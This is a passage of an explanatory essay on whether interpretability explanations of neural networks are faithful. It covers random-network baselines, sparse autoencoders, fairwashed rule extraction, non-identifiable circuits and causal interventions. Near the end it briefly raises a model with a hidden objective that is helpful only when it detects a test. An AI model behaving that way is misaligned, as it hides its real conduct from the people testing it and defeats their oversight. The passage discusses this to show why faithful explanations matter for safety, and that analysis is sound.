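The third version is less random than it sounds, because each direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues avoided this difficulty in a separate experiment, where they trained four types of autoencoder on artificial data built from 3,200 known features. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild a layer's values fairly well from the wrong features.

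### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotional situations. The analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on noise produce about 500 false positives.

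In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues use "dead salmons" to mean explanations that a method produces from a network known to contain nothing relevant. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average calculated from a sample. Researchers should state which questions the explanation is meant to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They should then compare it with explanations of random networks and report how uncertain it is.

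For the comparison, researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to B random ones, and give each explanation a score, such as its accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network were no different from the random ones, each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to have the highest score, so the trained network would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With 19 random networks it is 0.05, and with 20 it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are enough to fall below the usual threshold. But if one of the 20 matches the trained network, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 random networks, p stays below 0.05 when up to four match the trained network, since 5/101 is about 0.0495.

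The same arithmetic works for other random comparisons. Of the 1,000 random patches that DeGrave and colleagues swapped as a control, none affected the positive X-ray as much as the side marker did, which gives p = 1/1,001. Four affected the negative X-ray more than the marker did, which gives p = 5/1,001, or about 0.005. Both results are strong, but they apply only to that pair of X-rays.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to BERT, an older language model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell from BERT's internal values whether a sentence from a film review was positive or negative, and did the same for 100 random copies of BERT. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random copies. In a similar test on parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did significantly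 better than the random copies. Guessing is too easy a comparison because classifiers can detect words such as "terrible" even from the values in random layers.

However, the paper calls beating random networks a "low bar". Passing the test shows that training made a difference, but an explanation can pass and still be wrong about what the difference was. The test can also take a lot of computing time, although the paper says it need not. Korznikov's autoencoders took about 12 hours each to train on one graphics processor, so a comparison with 20 random networks would take about 240 hours for a single layer.

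Reporting uncertainty would also reveal that an autoencoder's features depend partly on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only those numbers and trained autoencoders on the same language model and the same text. In one case, only 30% of the 131,000 features were the same in different runs. If a researcher trains one autoencoder and publishes its features, readers can't tell which would appear again. Barez and colleagues note recent calls for interpretability research to make reproducible and falsifiable claims.

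### Two rule sets with the same answers

Rules extracted by querying a network, as Trepan does, easily pass the randomisation test, because a random network gives different answers and so produces different rules. High fidelity therefore shows that the rules depend on the network, but not that they are faithful, meaning that they describe how the network reaches its answers.

Suppose a bank's network has judged 1,000 loan applications. It refused all 300 applicants from the eastern district and accepted the other 700. As it happens, all 300 had been in their jobs for less than a year, and none of the 700 had. Two rule sets then match the network on every application:

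- Refuse anyone from the eastern district, and accept everyone else.
- Refuse anyone who has been in their job for less than a year, and accept everyone else.

Both explanations have a fidelity of 100%, but at most one describes what the network does, and the bank can't tell which from the fidelity score. They predict different decisions for an applicant from the eastern district with ten years in the same job, so the bank could test them by inventing such an applicant and running the network.

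A bank might prefer not to run that check. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) presents a program that searches for rules that agree closely with an unfair model but look much fairer than it is. The program found such rules for models trained on real data. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), found that the misleading rules could also fit the model's decisions about people outside the group the rules were chosen to explain, so checking fidelity on fresh cases may fail to expose them.

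### Several accounts of one network

The bank's two rule sets disagree about some applicants, so more queries can tell them apart. Other explanations agree on every possible input. For example, XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network could compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both always give the same answer, so only looking inside the network can show which one it uses, if either.

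Even examining a network's internals may not show which explanation of it is correct. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence allows only one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are identifiable. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then searched it exhaustively and found 85 parts that could each compute XOR with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each part as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations in total, most of them incompatible.

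The researchers knew every weight and could try every input, so missing data did not cause the many explanations. The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which might help with large models, since they do many things. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

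They also ask whether it matters that a network can have several plausible explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results, so someone who only wants predictions can use either. Similarly, an engineer can accept several explanations of a network if they give the same predictions for everything the engineer might do with it. The danger is that explanations that have agreed on every test so far may disagree about a later situation.

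### Changing the network to find out

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, distinguish methods that observe a network from methods that intervene by changing the network or its inputs. Interventions can rule out explanations that observation can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network has one input, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, that each copy the input. The output is 1 if either unit is 1.

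Unit A alone is enough to produce the right output, and so is unit B. Three explanations therefore fit: the network uses A, it uses B, or it uses both. A preference for simple explanations can't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable. But suppose the input is 0 and a researcher forces one unit to 1:

| | Output with no change | Output with A forced to 1 | Output with B forced to 1 |
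|---|---|---|---|
| The network | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction if only A matters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction if only B matters | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction if both matter | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only the last explanation predicts every result. The researcher in this example knows which units to force, but in a large network, finding the right intervention takes most of the effort.

Interventions can also mislead. In a common test, researchers run a network on two inputs, copy the internal values that supposedly represent some quantity from one run to the other, and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. The test requires a map from the network's internal values to the quantities in the explanation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly mild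 assumptions.

They also showed this in practice, using a task where the model completes a sentence about one person giving something to another by filling in the recipient's name. Language models with random weights can't do this, but they scored 100% on the intervention test when the map was flexible enough, because the map itself performed the computation that the explanation attributed to the network.

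Allowing only linear maps, which multiply and add, avoids the problem but could miss anything that a network represents non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly defends the restriction. It reports that nobody had yet found a quantity that a pretrained large language model uses and represents non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do have such representations. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a language model trained, so the map's complexity may itself be a useful measure.

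Even with linear maps, a good result doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the small XOR network, 159 different ways of matching the units to two candidate algorithms passed the intervention test perfectly. Editing facts is also an intervention, and Korznikov's partly random autoencoders did it as well as ordinary ones. Interventions are stronger evidence than maps or descriptions, but they also need to be compared with random baselines.

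### Which of the 1995 reasons need faithfulness?

Rules for a knowledge base need neither faithfulness nor fidelity, because they only have to be true.

Data exploration also doesn't require faithful explanations if someone tests the result independently, as the knot researchers did with their proof. But an explanation that ignores the network is a poor source of ideas, and a scientist who follows it may waste months in the laboratory.

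Fidelity is enough for verification if someone has proved it for every permitted input. An engineer with that proof does not need to know how the network reaches its answers.

In practice, an explanation must be faithful to predict where a network will generalise badly. Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs would be enough in principle, but anyone who had the inputs to measure it could usually run an external test instead. Without such inputs, an explanation can predict the failure only if it describes what the network relies on.

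Safety-critical uses need faithful explanations for the same reason whenever the safety argument covers inputs that engineers have neither tested nor proved safe. A hidden objective is the extreme case, because the explanations "the model is helpful" and "the model is helpful only when it detects a test" can have equal fidelity on every test that the model detects.

The people affected by a decision have the most direct need for a faithful explanation. If the explanation didn't have to be faithful, the phone operator could give CK a reason that fits all its past refusals but had nothing to do with its decision to refuse CK.
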